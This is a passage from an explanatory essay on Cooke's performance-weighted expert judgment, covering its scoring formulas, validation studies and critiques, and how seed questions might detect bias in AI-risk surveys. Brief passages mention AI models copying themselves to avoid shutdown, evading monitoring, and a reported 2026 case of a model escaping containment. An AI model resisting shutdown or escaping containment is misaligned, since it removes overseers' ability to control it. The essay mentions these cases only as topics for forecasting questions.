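The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into those intervals in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst finds the actual shares, s, and measures how far they are from p:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

An empty interval adds nothing to the total, which is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. If an expert's probabilities are right, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable exceeds the expert's result, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

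Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. Three of the true values fall outside Expert A's 90% ranges and seven fall outside Expert B's, compared with about one expected for a well-calibrated expert. A's miscalibration statistic is 20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.3 ln 0.67 + 0.1 ln 2), or about 3.6. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 31% of the time.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
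|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% quantile | 2 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 3 | 1 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 3 |
| 2N·I(s, p) | 3.6 | 21.1 |
| Calibration score | 0.31 | 0.0001 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.17 | 0.0001 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 99.93% | 0.07% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

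Calibration isn't enough, because an expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to help anyone. The model therefore also gives each expert an information score, which measures how concentrated their probabilities are. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range's width that lie in an expert's four intervals, the score for the question is:

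0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The expert's information score is the average over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while answers of 40, 50 and 60, which span half the range, score roughly twice as much, at 1.15. The table assumes that A's and B's answers are typically about that wide.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, but experts with a calibration score below a cut-off get zero weight. The analyst usually tries several cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined answers score best on the seed questions. For each target question, the combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

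B's narrower ranges double the information score but hardly affect the weight. Colson and Cooke say that information scores typically vary by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Experts therefore can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

### Nine experts on the Great Lakes

Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species arriving by ship had done to fishing and other uses of the US Great Lakes. The 13 seed questions asked for 2006 figures that government agencies hadn't yet published, such as the weight of fish landed commercially. The target questions included what those figures would have been if ships had never brought in the species, which nobody can observe.

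All nine were established specialists, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two billionths. The worst-calibrated expert had the highest information score, and the best-calibrated had the lowest. Two experts received all the weight, split 65% to 35%.

On the seed questions, the performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a combination that gave all nine experts equal weight. The two combinations gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted one's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

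### Testing the weights

An analyst can score a combination of experts on the seed questions as if it were another expert. Cooke and Goossens (2008) did this for 45 panels in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, multiplying each combination's calibration score by its information score. Performance weighting beat both equal weighting and the best single expert in 27 panels. In another 15, it gave the best expert all the weight, so the two tied. Equal weighting did best in one panel, and the best single expert did best in two. Performance weighting also beat equal weighting in 53 of a later set of 58 studies (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*).

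These results are in-sample, meaning that analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. Experts chosen for their answers to these questions would be expected to do well on them. The ideal test would use the target questions, but analysts ask experts about those because nobody knows the answers. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later obtained answers to the target questions in only two of the 45 early studies, and in none of the 33 reviewed from 2006 to March 2015.

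Researchers therefore use cross-validation, which means setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing the combination on the rest. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for the test, and researchers average the results over all 45. In Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, it would win at least that many about once in a thousand times.

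Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. The chance of that would be less than one in five million if the methods were equally good and the studies independent. The studies aren't fully independent, since six concerned enrolment in child health insurance, but that can't account for such a lopsided result.

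Performance weighting scored higher overall in these tests because its answers were more informative. Its average calibration score on the questions held back was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, but Cooke and colleagues multiplied calibration by information, and its narrower ranges more than made up for the difference. This helps a decision-maker who finds an equally weighted range too wide to use, but someone who mainly fears overconfidence has less reason to prefer performance weighting.

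The experts also did much better together than individually. Only 133 of the 516 experts in the 49 studies had calibration scores of at least 0.05. But in the 58 studies that Cooke lists, the equally weighted and performance-weighted combinations fell below 0.05 in only three studies each, even though the performance-weighted one had the advantage of being scored on the same questions that set its weights. Simply combining the experts' distributions removes most of the overconfidence, because when experts are too sure of different answers, their combined distribution is wide.

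Cooke invented the method and co-authored most of the tests, so he has a stake in these results. In *The effect of the number of seed variables* (2014), Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible way of dividing the seed questions and also found strong support for the method, though Mazzuchi later worked with Cooke on the 2019 paper. Cooke has made the data from the studies public, so sceptics can run their own tests.

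### What the 58% improvement compares

Cooke and colleagues also report that performance weighting brings predictions up to 58% closer to the truth than a simple average of the experts' medians. They calculated this by comparing a single best guess from each method with the true values.

The choice of baseline matters because averaging experts' medians can give a different result from combining their whole distributions and taking the median. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, two experts have medians of 1 and 9, and both think much higher values are possible. The average of their medians is 5, but the median of their combined distribution is 3.

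| Best guess | Published improvement | Typical error, if the baseline's is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average of medians (baseline) | – | 100 |
| Median of the equally weighted combined distribution | 29% | 78 |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 43% | 70 |
| Median of the performance-weighted combined distribution | 58% | 63 |

The published percentages are larger than the reductions in error. "58% closer" means the baseline's typical error was 1.58 times that of performance weighting, so performance weighting cut the error by about 37%.

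More than half of the 58% improvement comes from combining the experts' distributions with equal weights, which needs no seed questions and reduces the typical error from 100 to 78. Performance weighting then reduces it from 78 to 63, or by nearly a fifth. Even that figure may overstate the benefit, because Cooke and colleagues measured these errors on the same seed questions that set the weights. The 29% improvement from equal weighting doesn't have this problem, because equal weights don't depend on the seed questions.

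Averaging experts' ranges is riskier than averaging their medians. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke found that averaging quantiles, such as the ends of these ranges, produced a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies. When the experts' probability distributions were averaged with equal weights instead, the lowest score was 0.04.

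### Can experts game the score?

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly, and whether it works on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

Cooke and Goossens claim only that honesty is the best strategy in the long run and for average probabilities. The calibration score depends on how many true values fall in each interval, not on which ones, and an expert could exploit this. Suppose that 20 seed questions ask for percentages and the true answers all lie between 3% and 97%. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could give these answers:

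- 1%, 98% and 99% on nine questions
- 1%, 2% and 99% on another nine
- 97%, 98% and 99% on one
- 1%, 2% and 3% on the last

The true values would fall 9 times in each of the two middle intervals and once in each of the outer ones, giving a perfect calibration score of 1. The information score would be about 1.7, because the answers put most of the probability in tiny intervals. The product of the two scores would be about ten times Expert A's, so this person's judgements would dominate the combined answers to the target questions.

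An analyst who interviewed the person would notice such absurd answers, but a milder version would be harder to spot. The method therefore doesn't eliminate strategic reporting, although it makes cheating harder than just stating a false number.

### How much depends on a few questions

To test the method on new questions, Clemen and other researchers removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the combined answer on the removed question. Colson and Cooke report Cooke's reply that this test is biased because it gives experts more weight on the questions they answer badly. For example, removing one of the two questions on which the true value fell below Expert A's range raises A's calibration score from 0.31 to 0.73, which gives A more weight on a question that A got wrong. Removing a question on which the true value fell between A's 5% and 50% quantiles lowers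 the score to 0.27.

Cooke's reply is a fair criticism of the test, but the same calculation shows a weakness in the method. If one of the ten true values had fallen in a different interval, A's score could have been as low as 0.047 or as high as 0.83. With ten questions, nobody can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value in each outer interval.

Cooke also replied that critics had made errors in their calculations. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) compares scores that Lin and Cheng published in 2008 with the original scores and finds large discrepancies. In a study of space debris, for example, Lin and Cheng gave the performance-weighted combination a score of 0.000006, while the original score was 0.25. Such errors weaken some of the evidence against the method, but correcting them doesn't make its weights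 more stable.

The weights can be unstable. For a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them got anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, not the particular weights in any one study.

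Unstable weights matter more when the leading experts give different answers, as they sometimes do. In a study of Dutch office rents, Cooke and Goossens removed each of the 16 seed questions in turn. For eight of the questions, this changed the combined distribution about as much as the experts differed from one another.

Ten questions are also too few for the chi-square approximation to be accurate. For Expert A, the exact chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly is about 0.36, rather than the approximation's 0.31. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions and warn against giving much importance to moderate differences in score. They describe two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions and differed only in four of their medians, but scored 0.83 and 0.39. They consider both experts well calibrated, but the formula would give one about twice as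 much weight as the other.

Cooke replies that ten questions can detect only gross differences between experts, but that panels usually contain them. The best and worst calibration scores in a panel generally differ by a factor of at least 10,000. This is a good reason to give little weight to Expert B, whose ranges missed seven times out of ten, but it doesn't justify choosing between two experts who both did reasonably well, which the method often does. In 13 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, one expert received all the weight.

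Supporters of the method say that experts with zero weight still contribute, because their answers help set the background range and often duplicate what the leading experts know. In an earlier ice sheet study that Hanea and Nane discuss, removing one zero-weight expert reduced the combined calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. The drop shows that such experts can matter, but it is also another sign that the combined score can be fragile.

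### Are the differences between experts luck?

Critics such as Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that experts differ in any lasting way that a short test could measure, according to Hanea, Burgman and colleagues in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. If the critics are right, the best performer on ten seed questions was just lucky, and equal weighting is the sensible choice.

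Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel. For each question, they randomly assigned the real experts' answers to the same number of imaginary experts, so an imaginary expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another person's answer to the second. Shuffling removes any consistent skill or habit, so the imaginary experts differ only by chance. The researchers repeated the shuffle 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels.

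The real panels tended to score higher than the shuffled ones, which they would not consistently do if experts differed only by luck. The real experts' average calibration score was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 of the 49 studies. In 20 studies it was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, when luck would produce only two or three such cases. Shuffling lowers the average because it mixes the few very good experts' answers with everyone else's. Combining all 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues put the probability of such results at less than one in a hundred billion if the differences were only luck.

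They also estimate that luck could fully explain the results of about 22% of the studies. That estimate is unreliable because it treats each p-value as the probability that luck explains the result, when a p-value is the probability of getting such a result if luck is the explanation.

The shuffling test is strong evidence that some experts consistently judge their own uncertainty better than others. It doesn't show that ten questions are enough to identify them, or that their advantage extends to the target questions. A habit of giving ranges that are too narrow would produce these results. That habit could well carry over from questions about this year's fish catch to questions about the catch in 2025, but it is less clear that it would carry over to a question that needs a different kind of reasoning.

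A forecasting tournament provides much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. From 2011, Hanea and colleagues took part in a four-year competition run by a US intelligence research agency, in which 150 of their participants answered questions about world events. In the later years, they put the previous year's best performers into one group without telling them. That group was more accurate than the others in every year it existed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Weighting its members' answers with Cooke's method made the group slightly more accurate, but that improvement wasn't statistically significant either.

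### Reputation as a substitute for testing

Good seed questions take time to write, but reputation appears to be a poor substitute for them. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. Experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance.

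Colson and Cooke add that in the six panels Burgman and colleagues reviewed, experts' rankings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication records, but not with performance. People may therefore agree on who the leading experts are because they see the same credentials, rather than because many of them have separately observed good judgement. Colson and Cooke also report that weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can produce combined answers with "unacceptably low" calibration scores.

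Burgman and colleagues compared experts with one another, so their results don't show that expertise is useless or that a random member of the public would do as well. A scientist can also deserve a high reputation for designing experiments or developing theories without being good at putting probabilities on uncertain quantities.

Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Hanea and colleagues studied tournament participants who had answered at least 20 questions and found little sign that those who gave narrower ranges around their probabilities were more accurate or better calibrated. Trusting whichever expert sounds most certain would probably work no better than choosing one at random.

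In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming and colleagues report that 76 people with different employers answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef before discussing them with anyone. Academic title, age and previous experience of giving expert advice about the reef made no clear difference to performance. People who had published at least one technical report or scientific paper were somewhat better calibrated than those who had published nothing.

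Performance also didn't clearly differ among the 33 participants from universities, the 25 from government and the 18 from elsewhere, such as consultancies and campaign groups. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference, and none of the participants were estimating the danger of their own employer's products.

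## Can seed questions reveal bias about AI catastrophe?

Seed questions about AI could identify experts who are generally overconfident, but they would probably miss a bias that affects only estimates of catastrophe. A campaigner could predict next year's benchmark scores and cybercrime losses very well and still exaggerate the chance of extinction. A more direct approach is to ask experts questions whose answers would support one side of the dispute, and check whether their errors favour their own side.

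### What a good seed question would ask

As in other fields, a seed question about AI should come from the expert's own subject, and the analyst should know the answer or be about to learn it. The expert shouldn't know the answer, but expertise has to help in estimating it. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used Cooke's method, explains that a subject-matter expert isn't expected to know the exact value but should be able to give a narrow range that contains it.

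A seed question should call for the same kind of judgement as the target question, and for AI this is the hardest condition to meet. To estimate the chance of extinction, an expert has to judge what AI systems will be able to do, whether people will keep control of them and how governments will respond. Predicting a benchmark score requires only the first of these judgements. Colson and Cooke warn that decision-makers will reject performance weights if they don't think the seed questions test the ability to answer the target questions. They also note that nobody may have any skill at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour.

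The table lists some candidates, roughly from the least to the most closely related to catastrophe.

| Type of question | Example | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The best model's score on a hacking test at the end of next year | Whether anyone gets hurt |
| Government restrictions | Whether the US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028 | Whether the system was dangerous |
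| Incidents and losses | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI next year | How much of the loss AI caused |
| Failures in safety tests | Whether outside testers find that a leading model can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Whether people could contain it |
| Major harm | Whether an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Whether the harm could spread to all of humanity |

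The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel versions of three of these questions in Wave 9. Reported cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Analysts can't score those two forecasts when the 2026 figure comes out, because they won't yet know whether progress through 2030 will be slow or rapid. A seed question would need a forecast that doesn't depend on a scenario.

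Experts' scores on the question about government restrictions can depend heavily on how it defines a restriction. The median expert gave a 25% chance of such a restriction by 2028. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so an expert who had correctly foreseen a government crackdown would have got no credit for it.

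Incident counts depend on what companies disclose. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Experts could predict how many similar breaches will become public next year, but a low count might mean that companies became more secretive rather than safer.

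LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is the closest to AI catastrophe. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both groups estimated a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 15% to 18% by 2031. But a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as the question's threshold of 50, so an expert could be right about the smaller event and badly wrong about the larger one.

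### Measuring how close a question is

McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters how much the answer to each of their questions would change their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. They expressed the result as a percentage of what a forecaster would learn from being told whether it will happen.

A question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective scored 6.34%. Another, about whether AI systems would shut many people out of their money, elections, the internet or other parts of ordinary life by 2030, scored 3.55%. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Eight people are too few for a reliable ranking, and these eight were relatively sceptical about AI risk. The more worried experts cared more about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

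The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that both camps in the 2023 debate project learned little from questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities. Benchmark scores, though easy to collect, therefore provide little evidence about catastrophe. Karger and colleagues suggest using clusters of early indicators, each strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the others. Ten hacking benchmarks wouldn't qualify, because one improvement in AI could raise all ten scores.

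A question whose answer could change people's minds about extinction isn't necessarily a good test of skill. If nearly everyone correctly expects the answer to be no, almost everyone gets a good score.

### A bias that appears only on the target question

*Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* distinguishes experts who are too confident in their own judgement from experts who overestimate the likelihood of bad outcomes. Cooke's performance weighting is good at detecting overconfidence, but it can detect overestimation only if the same tendency also distorts the experts' answers to the seed questions.

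Suppose a campaigner and a colleague give identical, well-calibrated answers to 15 seed questions about benchmarks, so their forecasts get equal weight. The campaigner puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% and the colleague puts it at 5%, which makes their combined estimate 15%. If the campaigner would have said 5% without years of campaigning, then campaigning has raised the combined estimate by ten points, and the seed questions don't reveal this. They also wouldn't reveal the bias if the colleague were an AI builder whose job had lowered their estimate from 25% to 5%.

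In Murrie's study, working for one side changed forensic experts' scores less on the tool based mostly on facts. Benchmark questions also rely mostly on facts, so they could miss much of the bias in estimates of extinction.

Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested weighting experts by their answers to questions outside their field. These weights performed about as well as weights based on relevant questions, but neither set improved calibration over equal weighting, and experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different subjects. The weights probably measured mostly general habits, such as how wide a range an expert gives, which reveal little about whether campaigning has changed someone's view of extinction. Hemming and colleagues recommend equal weights when analysts can't find relevant seed questions.

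Results from the 2022 tournament suggest that performance weights based on its questions would barely change the panel's average estimate of AI risk. The effect of weighting on an average is:

weighted average − simple average = r × c × s

Here r is the correlation between experts' weights and their risk estimates, c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and s is the standard deviation of the estimates. If c is 1 and s is 10 percentage points, a correlation of −0.1 means that weighting lowers the average by only one percentage point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero.

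The combined estimate could still change a lot if one expert received all the weight, as often happens with Cooke's method. It would then equal that expert's estimate, which might be 0.1% or 30%. But if accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, the direction of the change would be due to chance.

### Waiting for disasters that don't happen

Questions about serious harm are closer to the target, but serious harm is rare, so each answer provides little evidence. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance to each of a set of independent disasters and another gives each of them 5%. Whenever a disaster fails to happen, the evidence favours the lower estimate by 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. If none of them happens, the number needed to favour the lower estimate by ten to one is:

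n = ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 55.8

It therefore takes 56 disasters that don't happen. One that happened would favour the higher estimate by five to one, enough to cancel the evidence from about 39 that didn't. Even if 1% is the correct probability for each disaster, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the 56 will happen.

The number falls quickly when the events are more likely, even if one expert's estimate remains five times the other's.

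| Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Non-events needed for ten-to-one evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 574 |
| 1% | 5% | 56 |
| 10% | 50% | 4 |

Good seed questions should therefore be about events that at least some experts consider fairly likely. Karger and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear war. They put the chance of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo below one in 100,000, though it would greatly increase fears of extinction. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change those fears. The researchers advise forecasters to look for questions about events between these extremes.

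The calculation also assumes that the disasters are independent, but AI disasters have common causes, such as a sudden improvement in hacking ability or a failure of the same safety method at several companies. If all 56 would happen together or not at all, their absence would count as one piece of evidence and favour the lower estimate by only 1.04 to 1. Real sets of questions would fall between full independence and this complete dependence.

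One recent survey could provide evidence sooner, because it covers a short period and its experts gave high probabilities. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030, Axios reports. The experts gave 18 of those risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. That is hard to reconcile with LEAP's implied 15% to 18% chance of a much smaller event by 2031, although the MIT risks surely overlap.

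The two surveys also define harm differently. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts civilisation-scale intangible harms, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. A campaigner and a builder could look at the same world in 2030 and disagree about whether privacy had collapsed. To test these forecasts for bias, analysts would need separate probabilities for deaths and financial losses, which they can count.

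### Which way do the errors lean?

Analysts could test for bias more directly by recording the direction of each error as well as its size. They would write equal numbers of questions where a high answer supports more concern about AI and where it supports less. An error would count as positive if the forecast made AI look more dangerous than it turned out to be, and negative if it made AI look safer.

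In this invented example, all the answers are percentages. High answers to the first three questions support more concern, and high answers to the last three support less.

| Question | Outcome | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests in which a model resists shutdown | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Companies reporting a serious AI incident | 30 | 38 | 22 | 38 |
| Rise in cybercrime losses | 40 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
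| Dangerous requests that models refuse | 80 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Planted attacks that monitoring software catches | 70 | 62 | 62 | 78 |
| Known flaws that developers fix within a month | 25 | 13 | 37 | 37 |
| **Average size of error** | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average error towards concern** | – | +10 | 0 | 0 |

The three experts are equally inaccurate, but only A's errors consistently make AI look more dangerous. If A campaigns for more concern, bias would produce this pattern. B's errors go in both directions and cancel out. C guesses too high on every question, which would have looked like exaggerated fear if analysts had asked only the first three.

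If all three experts gave equally informative 90% ranges that contained every outcome, Cooke's method would give the most influence over the combined estimate to A, whose errors all lean towards concern. The calibration score would then depend on how many outcomes fell above and below each expert's median. A overestimated three answers and underestimated three, so A would score 0.74, the highest score possible with six questions. B would score 0.58 and C 0.02.

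Analysts would also need to allow for surprises that affect everyone's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the progress of language models. If faster progress supports more concern, both groups' errors leaned towards less concern, even though the AI experts were more worried. Analysts could correct for this by subtracting the average error of experts who haven't taken a side. If campaigners' errors averaged +10 and uncommitted experts' averaged +8, the campaigners' adjusted error would be only +2.

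Choosing questions that clearly help one side is difficult. Rapid progress on benchmarks helps both campaigners who warn about powerful AI and builders who want to sell it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers LEAP forecasts of longer lives and greater wealth. Such forecasts don't necessarily favour the less worried side, because someone who expects AI to be extremely powerful may expect both great benefits and great danger, as Müller and Bostrom's conference attendees did. Questions about whether safety measures work separate the two sides more clearly.

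For builders, seed questions could cover their employer's products and a rival's. Suppose staff at two AI companies predict how often each company's next model will break rules in the same safety test. If each group underestimates its own model's failures more than the other group does, general optimism about AI can't explain the difference. Michaely and Womack's study of share analysts relied on a similar comparison.

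The test needs many questions, especially when judging individuals. If an unbiased expert's errors were equally likely to go either way, the errors on all six questions would lean towards the expert's own side once in 64 times. With 20 independent questions, at least 15 errors would lean that way about 2% of the time, so about two in a panel of 100 unbiased experts would look biased by chance. The test is better suited to comparing groups, whose members' random errors should partly cancel out. Karger and colleagues favour a statistical model that separates systematic bias from random noise and from differences in information. Analysts could adapt it by recording every forecast in terms of how dangerous it makes AI look.

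A consistent lean still wouldn't reveal its cause. People who honestly overestimate the danger may be more likely to become campaigners, or a campaigner may have a mistaken theory that makes every risk look larger. Feedback would help distinguish honest mistakes from persistent bias. Someone who learns they have overestimated AI incidents three years in a row has good reason to lower next year's forecast. If uncommitted experts corrected similar errors and campaigners didn't, honest ignorance would be a less convincing explanation for the campaigners' errors.

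Finding no lean would be less informative. According to Krizan and Windschitl, people restrain their wishful thinking when they expect someone to check their answers. Experts could therefore answer every seed question carefully and still give a biased estimate of the risk of extinction, because they don't expect anyone to check that estimate.

### Checking a panel of language models

Some researchers already use questions with known answers to check methods for estimating AI risk. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, adapted the Delphi method, in which human experts give separate estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They had language models play five experts, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst, and had another model write the summary.

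They wanted estimates of quantities nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that an attacker using AI will succeed in developing malware. To check the method, they used the success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel for a single round of estimates based on the remaining results and descriptions of the agents.

Estimates from panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated strongly with the real success rates, at 0.91 to 0.98 depending on the model and benchmark. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The panels' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

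Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI agent had taken the test. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. Guessing near the average of the remaining results would produce a negative correlation, because removing a high score lowers that average. The check therefore mostly tested whether the models could judge how capable an AI system is compared with others.

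Models with similar accuracy on these benchmarks still gave different estimates of risk. When the panels estimated the chance of successful malware development, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one group of human experts by an average of 5 points. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from the same group's by 12.8 points. A second group of human experts differed from the first by 16.6 points, so we can't use the human answers to determine which model was closer to the truth. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that their checks can't provide final proof for quantities nobody can observe.

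The gap between panels was also larger for some distant outcomes. Lorenz and Fritz had the models repeat an earlier study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. In a high-warming scenario, one model's median estimate for 2300 was 2.6 times the other's. Two forecasters can therefore do about equally well on questions with known answers and still disagree widely about the distant future. Human experts on AI catastrophe present the same difficulty.

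One apparent disagreement came from an unclear question. Lorenz and Fritz asked about the size of ransom payments, and their briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question concerned only victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Campaigners and builders could also read a question differently, so analysts using a signed-error test would need to check how each group understood it before treating a difference in their errors as bias.

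Using language models to make the estimates doesn't remove the problem of builders' interests either, because AI companies train the models. Lorenz and Fritz didn't test whether a model's estimates favour its developer. Researchers could test this by asking models from several companies to predict safety failures in their own developer's systems and in the other companies' systems.

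## What should surveys of AI risk change?

Organizers of AI risk surveys should record each expert's stake in the subject and publish separate estimates for campaigners, builders and everyone else. Seed questions aren't enough on their own, because they would probably miss a bias that affects only estimates of catastrophe. Organizers could also borrow from the procedures of nuclear and food regulators, who have long relied on experts with a stake in the answer.

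### Advocates and evaluators in earthquake studies

In the 1980s, two large studies used expert judgement to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and got significantly different results. Two US government agencies and an industry research institute later asked a committee of seven, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to recommend a better method. The committee concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that such differences came from the procedures and not from technical disagreements. The current version of its rules, also known as SSHAC, is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

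The rules separate the people who argue for a model from the people who judge it. A proponent might argue for a formula that predicts how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. Proponents must explain the evidence, admit the model's limitations and answer challenges at a workshop, but they have no say in how much weight the model gets. A team of evaluators hears the proponents of competing models and decides the weights. The evaluators must justify those weights in writing, and explain why they left out any model that other scientists have proposed.

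A separate panel of reviewers follows the study from the start. Reviewers serve as individuals and must not represent their employers. Whatever they think of the result, they check whether the evaluators considered every relevant model and justified their choices.

Evaluators may have a history in the dispute, and may even have invented one of the models if they are willing to criticise it. They can also act as a proponent for part of a workshop, if everyone present knows they have switched roles and they return to being impartial afterwards. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that people who did this were willing to reveal weaknesses in their own models, and in some cases proposed that the team not adopt them. The leader must remove an evaluator who won't stop favouring one side. A conflict of interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but the commission recommends documenting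 it.

The commission is probably too optimistic about how easily people can change roles, since Engel and Glöckner found that the bias can outlast the role. Neither warnings nor reminders clearly helped in the experiments on bargainers and law students, although the commission holds that making experts aware of cognitive bias is the most effective remedy. The rule that proponents must present their model's limitations has better support, because a similar exercise worked in Babcock's bargaining experiment.

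The rules also require analysts to show evaluators only relative results early in a study, such as which assumption matters most, because evaluators who know the overall hazard may adjust a model to get the answer they expect. An AI survey could similarly leave other people's p(doom) figures out of its materials until respondents have given their first estimate.

The commission tells evaluators to leave out models they consider indefensible rather than give them a small weight for the sake of inclusiveness. That power would be dangerous in a study of AI catastrophe, where some experts consider the whole case for extinction indefensible and others think the same of the case for safety. The written reasons and independent reviewers would therefore matter more there than they do in earthquake studies.

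### Declared interests in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers Cooke's performance weighting, Delphi, and the Sheffield method, in which experts discuss a question until they agree on one probability distribution. The working group included Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who doubt that performance weights measure lasting skill, and Anca Hanea, who has defended testing experts.

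EFSA also distinguished the people who decided from those who only informed them. Its *Minutes of the 21st web-meeting of the Working Group* (2014) list five experts as members and another, Tine Hald, as a "hearing expert", and record that EFSA screened declarations of interest.

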